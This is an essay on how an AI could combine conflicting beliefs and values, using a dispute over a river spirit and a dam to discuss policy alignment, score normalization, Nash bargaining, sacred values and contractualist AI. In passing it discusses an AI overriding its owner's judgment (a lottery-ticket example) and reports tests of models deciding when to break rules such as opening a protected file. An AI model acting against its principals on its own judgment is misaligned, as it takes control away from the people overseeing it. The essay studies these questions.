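### A sentence that everyone accepts

Even if people write and vote on every sentence themselves, agreement on a sentence may hide disagreement about what it means. Suppose Ana proposes "The river should be respected", meaning that nobody should disturb the spirit. Ben agrees because he wants clean water and healthy fish, and Chloe agrees because she remembers the last flood and thinks people should take the river's power seriously. The next table gives the scores of five sentences under the formula that Huang and colleagues used, with Ana as one group and Ben and Chloe as another.

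| Sentence | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river should be respected | agree | agree | agree | 1 |
| The spirit should be left in peace | agree | disagree | disagree | 0 |
| Build the dam at the pool | disagree | agree | agree | 0 |
| Build no dam | agree | disagree | disagree | 0 |
| Build the dam upstream | agree | agree | agree | 1 |

"The river should be respected" gets the highest score but doesn't settle anything about the dam. Ana thinks it rules out building at the pool, while Ben and Chloe think a well-built dam there is respectful. The people who voted for Mongin's bridge had conflicting reasons, but they wanted the same bridge. Lawyers call an agreement incompletely theorised when people accept a result without agreeing on the reasons for it, but Ana, Ben and Chloe agree only on the words.

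The scoring rule rewards vague sentences, because they give each group less to object to. The public's constitution has several, such as the instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". One proposed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both would have settled more, but they failed for lack of agreement across the groups. Huang and colleagues also left it to the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. If "respect the river" and "help people get cheap power" both became principles, the model would have to decide what respect requires, and it would then be using its own picture of the river.

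More careful wording can at least show what people disagree about. If Ben would care about a real spirit, he and Ana might both accept "If a spirit lives in the pool, nobody should destroy its home". They would then know that they disagree about whether the spirit exists, not about how to treat one. Like the earlier separation of beliefs from utilities, this is useful but doesn't settle the choice of dam, because Ben thinks the condition is false.

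"Build the dam upstream" does choose one. Ana scores that option 90, Ben 80 and Chloe 70, so it passes if each of them agrees with any proposal they score at 70 or more. The sentence works because it names an action that all three can observe, so they don't have to share a concept of respect or of the river. The vote is a rough way of collecting their scores, and the result depends on how the method turns scores into votes. If Chloe agreed only with proposals she scored above 75, the upstream dam would fail too.

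## Let each person score actions, then put the scores on one scale

Turning the three rows of scores into yes-or-no votes throws away most of the information in them. An AI could instead work out how good each action looks to Ana, Ben and Chloe, given everything each of them believes and wants, then put the three rows of scores on a common scale and add them. Nobody has to find a counterpart for the spirit in Ben's picture of the river, because the spirit has already affected Ana's scores.

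### Policy alignment

Demski set out the first half of this idea in *Policy Alignment* (2018). There, as in his later example of an AI that believes in a blue-cheese moon, he objects to combining a person's values with the AI's own beliefs. What people want from a helper is that it does the things they would prefer it to do. For a perfectly rational person H and an AI with evidence e, this is the action a with the highest

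Σₛ P_H(s | the AI does a when its evidence is e) × U_H(s)

where s runs over the possible states of the world, P_H gives the person's probabilities and U_H gives the person's utilities. The AI that Demski criticises uses the same utilities with its own probabilities.

The two kinds of AI act differently when a plan looks very good according to the AI's beliefs but very bad according to the person's, and there is no time to test who is right. The first AI carries out the plan. Demski's AI doesn't, because the person wouldn't want it to. He thinks this also makes his AI easier to correct, since it can believe that its plan is good and still recognise that people would rather it deferred to them.

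The utilities used earlier for Ana's doubts put no dam at 0. If there is a spirit, the pool is at −100 and upstream at −10. If there isn't, they are at 100 and 80. An AI that is sure there is no spirit, and combines that belief with Ana's utilities, builds at the pool. Demski's formula uses Ana's certainty that there is a spirit, which gives −100 for the pool, −10 for upstream and 0 for no dam. Adding 100 to each number produces her original row of 0, 90 and 100. Demski wrote about one person, but an AI can apply the formula to each of the three in turn.

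### Why beliefs and wants are hard to separate

Demski also doubts that an AI could reliably separate a person's beliefs from their values. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies one obstacle, that different combinations of goals and ways of planning can produce the same behaviour. If Ana walks the long way round the pool, she may want to avoid it, or she may want to reach it but plan badly.

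The obstacle that concerns Demski remains even if everyone is perfectly rational. He describes an agent that wants as much love as possible and sees no value in a universe where love isn't real. The agent appears to ignore evidence that love isn't real. An observer could conclude either that the agent thinks such a universe is very improbable or that it doesn't care what happens there. Both explanations predict the same actions. Demski credits the general result to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker.

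Suppose that a doubtful Ana gives the spirit a probability of 0.5 and has the utilities above. The upstream dam is then worth 35 to her, and the other two options are worth 0. Now suppose instead that she gives the spirit a probability of only 0.2 but cares more about it. The upstream dam has a utility of −25 if the spirit exists and 50 if it doesn't, and the other dam has utilities of −250 and 62.5. The upstream dam is again worth 35 and the other options 0, because each probability multiplied by its utility gives the same product as before. Ana's choices about dams therefore can't show which of these two sets of probabilities and utilities she has.

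An AI that replaced Ana's belief with its own would have to tell the two Anas apart. If it gave the spirit a probability of 0.1, it would value the dam at the pool at 80 and the upstream dam at 71 for the first Ana, and at about 31 and 43 for the second. It would therefore build at the pool for the first and upstream for the second. Demski's AI needs only the products, so it doesn't have to tell them apart.

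The argument is weaker for people who can talk. If Ana sincerely says she is sure about the spirit, most people would take that as good evidence of what she believes, although it would be no help on Demski's view, which counts what people say about their preferences as one more kind of choice. Her choices between tickets for a coat would also be evidence, provided that she values a coat equally in every state.

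### When people's beliefs are poor

One objection is that human beliefs are often bad, so an AI that acts on them will make avoidable mistakes. A commenter on Demski's post imagined an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how it knows them. On this objection, the AI should buy the ticket even if its owner would disapprove.

Demski replied that the answer depends on what the owner thinks of the AI. Under the formula, the person judges the AI taking an action when it has certain evidence, not just the action itself. Owners who think the AI is reliable about lottery tickets will want it to buy whenever it is confident, but those who think it is unreliable have no reason to want that.

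This works well for the river. If Ana trusts the AI about water, her scores take its flood forecasts into account, and she may lower her score for an upstream site that it expects to fail. If she doesn't trust it about spirits, its opinion about them doesn't affect her scores. The AI can use much of what it knows without correcting her on the one belief she would refuse to give up.

However, a person who trusts the AI about nothing would be stuck with their own mistakes. Demski also concedes that real people's probabilities contradict each other, so the AI must decide which of them are errors and still has to correct people's beliefs, though to a lesser extent. People may also be unable to imagine some of the possibilities that matter. And the AI still needs its own beliefs to estimate what Ana would want. Demski thinks this is less dangerous because the AI then goes wrong only if it misjudges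 Ana, whereas an AI that acts on its own beliefs can understand her completely and still override her.

### Theories with no common unit

Before adding the three rows, the AI needs a rule that makes their scores comparable. Philosophers have worked on a similar problem in moral uncertainty, where one person is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that this person should, when possible, multiply the strength of each theory's reasons for an action by how likely they think the theory is to be true, then add the results. This requires a common unit for the strength of reasons. A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, but nothing in either theory determines which one's reasons are stronger.

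Even when two theories agree on some comparisons, that may not be enough to fix a single exchange rate between their scales. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both count saving two identical lives as twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a drug that gives Annie nine more years. Suppose the first theory counts years of life and the second counts their square root. If Annie is 16, the gain is 9 on the first (25 − 16) and 1 on the second (5 − 4). If she is 64, the gains are 9 and about 0.54. If we treat saving her life as equally valuable on both theories, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second. An AI could have the same problem if it matched Ana's scale to Ben's by treating a loss they both dislike as equally bad for each, since a lost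 cow and a lost roof might give different rates.

Some philosophers, such as James Hudson and Edward Gracely, concluded that there is no reasonable way to weigh such theories against each other. Gracely advised following whichever theory is most likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we can treat the theories like voters and choose a voting rule that suits the information the theories provide.

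Carrying their methods back to people changes some of the arguments, including one about fairness. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, want theories to have equal say over a person's decisions when that person has equal credence in them. They report the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that a theory with little at stake should count for little. This objection has much less force for people, because a person such as Ana can be treated unfairly.

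The weights also have a different basis. A theory's weight is the probability that it is true, but each person gets equal weight because everyone has a claim to be heard, whether or not they are right. If an AI that thought like Ben weighted Ana's row by the probability that her picture of the river is true, it would give her almost no weight, and the method would become another way of correcting her.

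### Three scales for the dam

Range scaling sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 100, and places the others proportionally in between. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories, and economists call the sum of the scaled scores relative utilitarianism. Ana, Ben and Chloe's rows are already on this scale.

Variance scaling gives every row the same spread. The AI subtracts a person's average score from each of their scores, then divides the result by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average). Ana's average is 63.3 and her standard deviation is about 45, so her row becomes −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82.

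The Borda count uses only the order of the options. In its simplest form, each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. MacAskill and colleagues also subtract a point for every option ranked above it, which handles ties better but makes no difference here.

| | Dam at the pool | Dam upstream | No dam | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 200 | 240 | 100 | Dam upstream |
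| Variance | 0.55 | 1.37 | −1.93 | Dam upstream |
| Borda | 4 | 3 | 2 | Dam at the pool |

The Borda count picks a different dam because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Ana loses 90 points if the dam moves from upstream to the pool, while Ben and Chloe gain 20 and 30. The Borda count treats each of these gains and losses as one place in a ranking. With three options, an option that everybody ranks second gets the average score, so it can win only if all three tie.

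MacAskill and colleagues recommend Borda for theories that only rank actions. In one of their cases, a judge can convict a man she believes innocent, order a retrial, or acquit him. Convicting him would prevent a deadly riot. She gives 35% credence to a theory that ranks the options in that order; 34% to one that ranks them retrial, acquittal, conviction; and 31% to one that ranks them acquittal, retrial, conviction. If she followed the most likely theory, she would convict him. Under Borda, the retrial gets 134 points, acquittal 96 and conviction 70, and a retrial seems a much better answer. MacAskill and colleagues reject Borda for theories that provide more than a ranking, because it ignores the extra information. People probably vary in the same way. Ben may be happy to put a number on his feelings about the dam, while Ana may be willing to say that harming the spirit is worse than losing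 the dam but not how much worse.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a principle of equal say to choose between range and variance scaling, a choice that otherwise looks arbitrary. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli had asked why theories should match on the gap between best and worst rather than between best and average. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar point about people, suggesting a scale that gives the worst option 0 and makes all the scores add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from the fact that a row giving every option the same score doesn't affect which option has the highest total, so a row's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest such flat row. For Ana, the nearest flat row gives all three options 63.3, and the straight-line distance to it is proportional to the standard deviation of her scores. Giving everyone equal say in this sense therefore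 means variance scaling.

Other measures of distance favour other methods. Counting only the largest gap, for example, leads to range scaling. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance partly because a second argument supports it. A tiny increase in any theory's weight should improve the expected result by the same amount, by that theory's own measure, and variance scaling is the only method that achieves this consistently. Their conclusion is tentative. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, wrote in his essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search had, in a certain sense, failed.

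The choice among the methods that keep intensities hardly matters for the dam. If Ben's and Chloe's rows each have a weight of 1, the upstream dam wins whenever Ana's weight is between about 0.56 and 15. Range and variance scaling both give Ana a weight well inside these limits, as do Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives.

A related method separates each person's beliefs from their utilities before adding. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, proves that six conditions together require a group to average its members' probabilities and add their range-scaled utilities. If the group's average probability that the spirit exists is one-third, and Ben would care about a real spirit but Chloe wouldn't, the dam at the pool scores about 233, the upstream dam 220 and no dam 100. Ana does worse than when she scores the actions herself, because the group replaces her certainty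 with a probability of one-third. The advantage is that the group no longer approves Ana and Ben's bet on the rain.

### Stakes without limit

Some beliefs make one outcome almost infinitely bad. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, that 0.0001% is enough that the person should hardly ever lie, even to save billions. A common scale prevents this by limiting how much can be at stake under any theory.

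The shared scale also limits how much weight one person's claims can carry. Suppose Ana believed that a dam at the pool would condemn everyone in the valley to eternal torment. The difference between her other two scores would be negligible by comparison, so her row would become 0, 100, 100. The totals would be 200, 250 and 100, and the upstream dam would win. But if she believed that any dam would condemn them, her row would be 0, 0, 100 and the totals 200, 150 and 100. The AI would then build at the pool despite her belief.

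Ben may think the scale is working properly, since otherwise anyone with a frightening enough belief could control the valley. Ana can object that the scale gives her neighbours' souls the same 100 points as Ben's electricity. An AI that used its own beliefs could reply that damnation is very unlikely. Demski's kind of AI can't give that reply, because it judges Ana's options by her beliefs.

Range scaling can also give too much power to people who divide everything into the acceptable and the forbidden. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer at the door asks for her family. If the scale covers everything she might ever choose, one lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of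 agony are on the first. Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory were 0.000001%. Variance scaling reduces the problem, because a theory that puts most options at one extreme or the other has a large variance, so its scores are scaled down more.

### Options that change the result

Scaling within one decision makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose having no dam, which was in last place, is no longer an option. Each person now has only a best and a worst option, so Ana gives 100 points to the upstream dam, and Ben and Chloe each give 100 to the dam at the pool. The pool dam wins by 200 to 100, and it also wins under variance scaling.

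Adding a terrible option can have the same effect. Suppose somebody proposes filling the pool with concrete, which Ana considers three times as bad as a dam there, and which Ben and Chloe like no better than having no dam. Ana's scores for the original options become 67, 97 and 100, and the totals become 267, 247 and 100. Nobody wants the concrete, but adding it narrows the gaps between Ana's other scores, so the pool wins. A water company that wanted the pool would have a motive to propose the concrete.

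Adding near-copies of an option can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose engineers add two more upstream sites, a few metres apart, that everyone ranks just behind the original one. The original upstream dam then gets 9 points and the dam at the pool gets 8, so the winner changes even though everyone still ranks the original options the same way.

These cases break a principle that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Its usual form allows the group's preference between two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Armstrong points out that no scaling method can satisfy it while also respecting unanimous preferences and not making one person a dictator. Brandl weakens the principle, using an example in which two people disagree completely about two options and both give a third the same score between 0 and 1. The strict principle requires the group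 to treat the third option, which could be an upstream dam, the same way whether that score is close to 0 (the worst) or close to 1 (the best).

Another remedy is to scale each person's scores across all the choices they might ever face. The list of options in any one decision then no longer affects the scale, and a person can have more at stake in some decisions than in others, as Ana presumably does where spirits are involved. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this version, partly because any method that scales within each decision can choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

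But scaling across all choices requires probabilities for which choices will come up, and people disagree about those probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that anyone who combines the preferences of people with different beliefs already has to settle on one set of probabilities. Letting people score actions by their own beliefs was meant to avoid that, but the AI would still need a shared forecast, at least of which decisions the valley is likely to face.

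### Exaggerated scores and beliefs

MacAskill and colleagues note that nobody has to worry about a moral theory lying about its ranking. People can lie, however, and as with Armstrong's point about irrelevant alternatives, no scaling method that respects unanimity and has no dictator is immune to this. If Ben reports a score of 30 for the upstream dam instead of 80, its total falls to 190 and the dam at the pool wins with 200. Any reported score below 40 would have the same effect.

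People can gain by exaggerating beliefs as well as scores. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, study a group whose members all want their common wealth to grow. The group must divide its money between an investment that pays in one state of the world and one that pays in the other. It asks the members how likely the first state is, averages their answers and puts that share of the money in the first investment.

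Suppose the first state is a wet year, which Ana thinks has a probability of 0.9 and Ben 0.6. If both report honestly, the average is 0.75, which is too high for Ben and too low for Ana. Each therefore adjusts their report to pull the average toward their own belief, until Ana reports 1 and Ben reports 0.2. The group then uses the average, 0.6, which is Ben's belief. Both think a wet year is more likely than not, but someone who saw only the reports would think they disagreed sharply.

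If Ana is certain that the spirit exists and Ben is certain that it doesn't, they already report the most extreme scores and cannot exaggerate further. Exaggeration is a danger when people are unsure, which is also when a group has the best chance of finding common ground. Chambers and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont on people who differ in both tastes and beliefs. If a rule always follows unanimous choices and never rewards lying, then in each state of the world one person alone must decide what happens.

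An AI that knew the three well might notice that Ben's 30 doesn't fit with how he talks about the upstream site. To correct it, the AI would have to be right about him and willing to overrule what he says he wants. Scoring by each person's own beliefs was meant to prevent that kind of interference. If the AI accepts the scores as reported, Ben and Chloe can always get the dam at the pool by scoring it 100 and everything else 0, since Ana can give the upstream dam at most 100 points against their 200.

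## Bargain or vote over actions

Adding up scores requires a way to convert Ana's points into Ben's, and people can exaggerate their scores to raise their side's total. Ana, Ben and Chloe could instead negotiate or vote, and an AI could run the process or predict its outcome. They would then have to agree only on what to do about the river, not on what is valuable or whether a spirit lives there.

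### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended such agreements in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He observed that people may agree, for different reasons, that the law should protect endangered species. Some think we owe this to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure species will supply a medicine. Sunstein thought judges should often leave such differences open, partly because the losing side can then accept a ruling without giving up its deepest ideals. Ana could accept an upstream dam because it spares the pool, and Ben because it brings most of the benefits.

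Mongin's impartial observer could not share such conflicting reasons. On Sunstein's view, the people involved need a decision they can live with, whether or not an observer could endorse their reasons for it.

The philosopher John Rawls wanted a more durable kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) explains that people in such a consensus keep their different values and agree only on principles for one area of life, which each may endorse for their own religious or philosophical reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. Rawls contrasted this with a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to break it. If Ben would move the dam to the pool as soon as he could, the agreement to build it upstream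 is a truce.

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon argues in *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016) that people with different perspectives sort the world into different categories, so they may not even see the same options. He proposes that they bargain over shared rules from their own perspectives and revise the rules as they learn how these work in practice.

Several AI researchers have applied similar ideas to machines. Gabriel argues that designers should look for a fair way of choosing an AI's principles. Even someone who had found the true morality could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful AI would impose one group's view on the rest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that people are unlikely ever to accept a single scale for ranking all consequences. It proposes that each kind of AI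 system follow norms negotiated for its particular job, as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such norms much more easily than on how to weigh everybody's preferences.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that ideal reasoners with enough time and information would all reach the same beliefs and values. They reject it for factual as well as moral questions, because communities also differ over what counts as evidence. One of their examples is that Christians believe each person has a soul and Buddhists deny it. They compare society to a quilt of communities held together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, and want each community to shape the AI systems it uses within limits set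 by the wider society.

This suits an AI that mostly talks to people, since one village's assistant can speak of the spirit and another's can avoid the subject, but a river is harder to divide. Leibo and colleagues accept that communities make demands on outsiders, as when indigenous groups press developers to negotiate under traditional land rules, and they leave such conflicts to institutions. But they say a society can be stable because of coercion, self-interest or inertia, not only because people believe its procedures are legitimate. The valley could therefore be stable even if Ana always lost, and its stability would not show that its decisions were fair.

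### Multiplying gains

John Nash published the best-known formal rule for bargaining in 1950. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, use it to define the ideal agreement that an AI should try to approximate. They treat a contract as an agreement that self-interested people join freely because each expects to do better with it than without it.

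The rule needs a fallback, which is what happens if the negotiation ends without agreement. A person's gain from an option x, written Δuᵢ(x), is their score for x minus their score for the fallback. The rule picks the option with the largest product

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

among the options that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. That restriction is necessary. If the fallback is the dam at the pool, having no dam gains Ana 100 points and costs Ben and Chloe 100 each. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so without the restriction the rule would pick the option that Ben and Chloe like least.

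If Ana doubled all her scores, every product would double and the same option would win, so the AI doesn't need to put people's scores on a common scale. But the rule can't account for one person having more at stake than another. It would treat Ana the same whether the spirit was the centre of her life or a minor concern, as long as her scores kept the same proportions.

The fallback has much more influence on the result. In the table below, the three people's scores never change.

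| If there is no agreement | Options that leave nobody worse off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No dam | No dam | No dam |
| Dam at the pool | Dam at the pool | Dam at the pool |
| A coin toss between those two | Dam upstream | Dam upstream |
| Each person gets their worst score | All three | Dam upstream |

If the fallback is no dam, Ana already has her favourite option and accepts nothing else. If it is the dam at the pool, the same is true of Ben and Chloe. If it is a coin toss, each of them expects 50 points, so the upstream dam gains Ana 40, Ben 30 and Chloe 20. In the last row, everyone's fallback score is 0. With scores written as fractions of 100, the upstream dam's product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The other two options have a product of 0, because each scores 0 for at least one person.

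The rule therefore leaves open the main moral question of what each person is entitled to without a deal. Ana can argue that the river runs freely now and anyone who wants to change it needs consent. Ben can argue that the valley floods now and nobody should be able to veto flood protection. The last row uses the same standard for everyone, but its outcome is impossible because Ana's worst score requires a dam at the pool and Ben's requires no dam.

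The last row is also open to the water company's trick of proposing to fill the pool with concrete. That proposal raises the dam at the pool to 0.67 on Ana's scale, which makes the dam's product 0.67, against about 0.54 for the upstream dam, so the company gets its site. Adding the concrete option would have no effect if the fallback didn't depend on the list of options.

Lying about scores still works to some extent. If Ben reports 30 for the upstream dam instead of 80, its product in the last row falls to 0.189, but it still wins because the pool's product stays at 0. However, Nash also allowed people to agree on lotteries. With honest scores, no lottery would improve on the upstream dam. With Ben's false score, the best product comes from a lottery with a 38% chance of the dam at the pool and a 62% chance of the upstream dam. By Ben's honest scores, that lottery is worth about 88 points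 to him, compared with 80 for the upstream dam.

### What people expect if talks fail

In real disputes, people may disagree about the fallback. Suppose that without a deal there will be either no dam or a dam at the pool, and nobody knows which. Ana prefers the upstream dam to this gamble if she thinks the chance of no dam is below 90%, Ben if he thinks it is above 20%, and Chloe if she thinks it is above 30%. If each of them thinks the chance is between 30% and 90%, they can agree on the upstream dam.

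But Ana may believe the spirit would drive the builders away, put the chance of no dam at 95%, and so turn down the upstream dam. If Ben and Chloe think protests are the only obstacle and put that chance at 10%, they turn down the upstream dam too. All three act sensibly given their beliefs, and the talks fail because they disagree about what exists.

Voting doesn't remove the need for a fallback. Under majority rule, the dam at the pool beats each of the other options by two votes to one. If Ben and Chloe can call a vote at any time, that dam is in effect the fallback for any negotiation, and they have no selfish reason to offer Ana anything. If a dam needs everyone's consent, Ana can veto it, as she can when the fallback is no dam.

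Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a veto of this kind. Most users might enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, but a policy could let copyright holders refuse. This policy could rest on respect for their ownership claim, or on the idea that everyone would support it after considering its benefits and drawbacks. Ana could ask for similar protection for the pool. Ben can recognise a copyright holder's claim because he agrees that the author exists. He does not believe there is a spirit to make a claim about the pool, so he would have to accept Ana's claim on her own behalf.

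### Paying people not to do harm

Critics object that bargaining rewards people who can harm others or want to. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 units of cheap power. Each values power in proportion to the amount, and neither gets any without a deal. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal, so each gets 50. Now suppose Ben would pour oil into the pool if the talks failed, and Ana would find this as bad as losing 40 units. If she receives x units, the product is (x + 40)(100 − x), which is largest when x is 30, so Ben gets 70. If Ben would also enjoy the damage as much as 20 units of power, the product becomes (x + 40)(80 − x), so Ana gets 20 and Ben gets 80.

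One reply is to exclude threats from the fallback. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, which would rule out the oil. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention theories that start from a fair bargaining position, and others that require an agreement to be justified to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. An AI could also ignore Ben's pleasure in the damage, as Harsanyi ignored malice. Gabriel discusses Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either Ana or Ben would have good reason to forbid threats.

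These replies work for the oil because Ana and Ben agree that it would damage the pool, but they disagree about the dam. Ana thinks Ben and Chloe are proposing to destroy someone's home, so offering them an upstream dam instead looks to her like rewarding people for threatening harm. Ben doesn't believe anyone lives there, and may think Ana is doing harm by blocking flood protection. If an AI removes harmful threats before the talks begin, it has to decide whether evicting the spirit is a harm, and that decision may determine the fallback.

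The veil of ignorance doesn't settle this either. Behind it, people don't know whether they will be believers, so they might agree to protect places that others hold sacred. But how much protection they chose would probably depend on whether they were protecting only the believers' feelings or possibly a spirit as well.

### Offers that harden opposition

Negotiators often settle differences with money. If the fallback is no dam, Ana loses only 10 points by accepting the upstream dam. Ben and Chloe could offer her free electricity worth 15 points to her, and all three could be better off.

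This assumes that Ana is willing to trade. Psychologists call a value sacred when a person refuses to weigh it against ordinary goods. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of Italian political groups, notes that such values need not be religious, since people can treat a flag or a national holiday as sacred. Early experiments on sacred values mostly used American students and unrealistic, hypothetical choices. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod) mentions work by Philip Tetlock and colleagues as an example of research with self-recruited students. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports that people in these experiments tended to be outraged when asked to trade a sacred value for a material reward, though they could accept trading one sacred value for another. Their commitments were fairly easy to change, which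 led some researchers to call them "pseudosacred".

Ginges and colleagues tested this with people in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises described to them. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade-off on the issue, however great the benefit to their people. By this definition, 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees were moral absolutists.

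Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version asked for a painful concession. For instance, settlers read about Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank, and refugees about giving up their right to return to their former homes. Another version added a material benefit, such as a billion dollars a year for 100 years, or a life free of the threat of violence. In the third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred, or made a symbolic gesture, without adding a practical benefit.

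Among non-absolutists, the material benefit reduced opposition, as bargaining theory predicts. Among absolutists, it increased both anger and support for violent opposition, while symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. The odds that a settler would express intense support for violence fell by three-quarters. Participants didn't think the symbolic deals were more likely to succeed, so better prospects of peace do not explain the change.

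The study's random assignment and large samples make it more convincing than surveys that only ask people whether they would trade away their values. But the deals were hypothetical, and participants only stated their reactions. The evidence that symbolic concessions reduced support for violence is also weaker than the evidence that they reduced anger. The researchers report a drop in support for violence among settlers and refugees but not among students, and the settlers' result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

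The anthropologist Scott Atran says that he, Ginges and Douglas Medin have also found that material offers can backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians (Library of Social Science, 2018). That makes the effect seem less peculiar to one conflict, although the same team did the work. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) argues more broadly that people whose identity is fused with a group and its sacred ideals resist negotiation even when doing so harms them greatly. Many of its cases are famous last stands, such as Thermopylae, and they can't show how often people with sacred values compromise. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, reports brain-imaging studies in which participants showed less activity in regions linked to deliberation when they said they would fight and die for sacred values. It warns that those studies chose people for their extreme views.

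Most people who value a river spirit are not in a violent conflict, so these results are only a rough guide to how Ana would react. She also gave the upstream dam a score of 90, which shows that she will accept slight harm to the spirit in return for a dam's benefits. She might still resent an offer of electricity if it made her consent look like a sale. Describing the upstream dam as a way to protect her neighbours' lives from floods might help, since people seem more willing to weigh one sacred thing against another than against a material benefit.

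Symbolic concessions would be harder to arrange, because Ben and Chloe may hold nothing sacred about the river that they could give up in return. They could apologise for surveying the pool without asking, or acknowledge that it is sacred to Ana. Ben can sincerely say that it is sacred to her, but not that a spirit lives there. Recognition can also be painful to give. In one of the deals that Ginges and colleagues described to settlers, the painful concession was to recognise the Palestinian right of return as legitimate, although no refugees would return.

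### Simulating the negotiation

An AI can't bring everyone together for every decision, so Levine and colleagues want it to approximate the agreements that people would reach. Their name for this is resource-rational contractualism, where "resource-rational" means making good use of limited time and computing power. An AI could follow a rule, which is like a stored agreement from earlier cases. It could also simulate a negotiation among the people affected, or get them to hold a real one, which Levine and colleagues think is especially important for new situations involving many parties. The AI should choose the method m with the highest expected value of

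(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using m)

This subtraction brings back a problem that Nash's rule avoided. If Ana's scores are doubled, the product doubles but the cost doesn't, so the AI might spend more effort on the case simply because her scores use bigger numbers. The formula still needs a way to set the scale of people's scores.

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could choose between following a rule and simulating a negotiation in 240 cases an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule was the right answer. Models told to reason from rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly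 perfect on both, but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method first fell in between, and they used rules more often for the easy cases and simulated negotiation more often for the hard ones.

The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers themselves, and for the hard cases they chose answers that a simulated negotiation can reach. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow instructions to reason this way, but not that real people would accept the results. The colleague and the AI also agree about what a file is and who owns it. If an AI simulated Ana as someone who trades the spirit's comfort for electricity, it might predict that an offer would please her when it would actually make her angry.

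### What the agreement leaves out

Even when people agree on an action, they have to describe it, and the description can depend on someone's world model. Suppose engineers find two upstream sites fifty metres apart. Ben sees them as the same option, but Ana thinks the spirit sleeps at one of them and would score a dam there at 0. If the three sign an agreement to build "upstream", they have used Ben's categories, and Ana may find out too late that she has accepted a dam where she thinks the spirit sleeps. This is easy to avoid by asking her while the options are being listed, but whoever writes the list has to know that the exact site might matter to her.

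General principles have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey in which Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics and found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. The documents differed on what these principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Gabriel therefore thinks talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. He adds that people would have to keep endorsing the principles after seeing them applied.

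An agreement about actions can also be hard to apply to cases that come up later. Suppose the valley builds the upstream dam, and five years later the engineers want to flush out silt, which would send muddy water through the pool for a week. Ana thinks this breaks the agreement, because she accepted the dam to keep the spirit's home undisturbed. Ben thinks the agreement was only about where to build. Since they never shared a reason for the agreement, they have no common basis for applying it to a case it doesn't mention.

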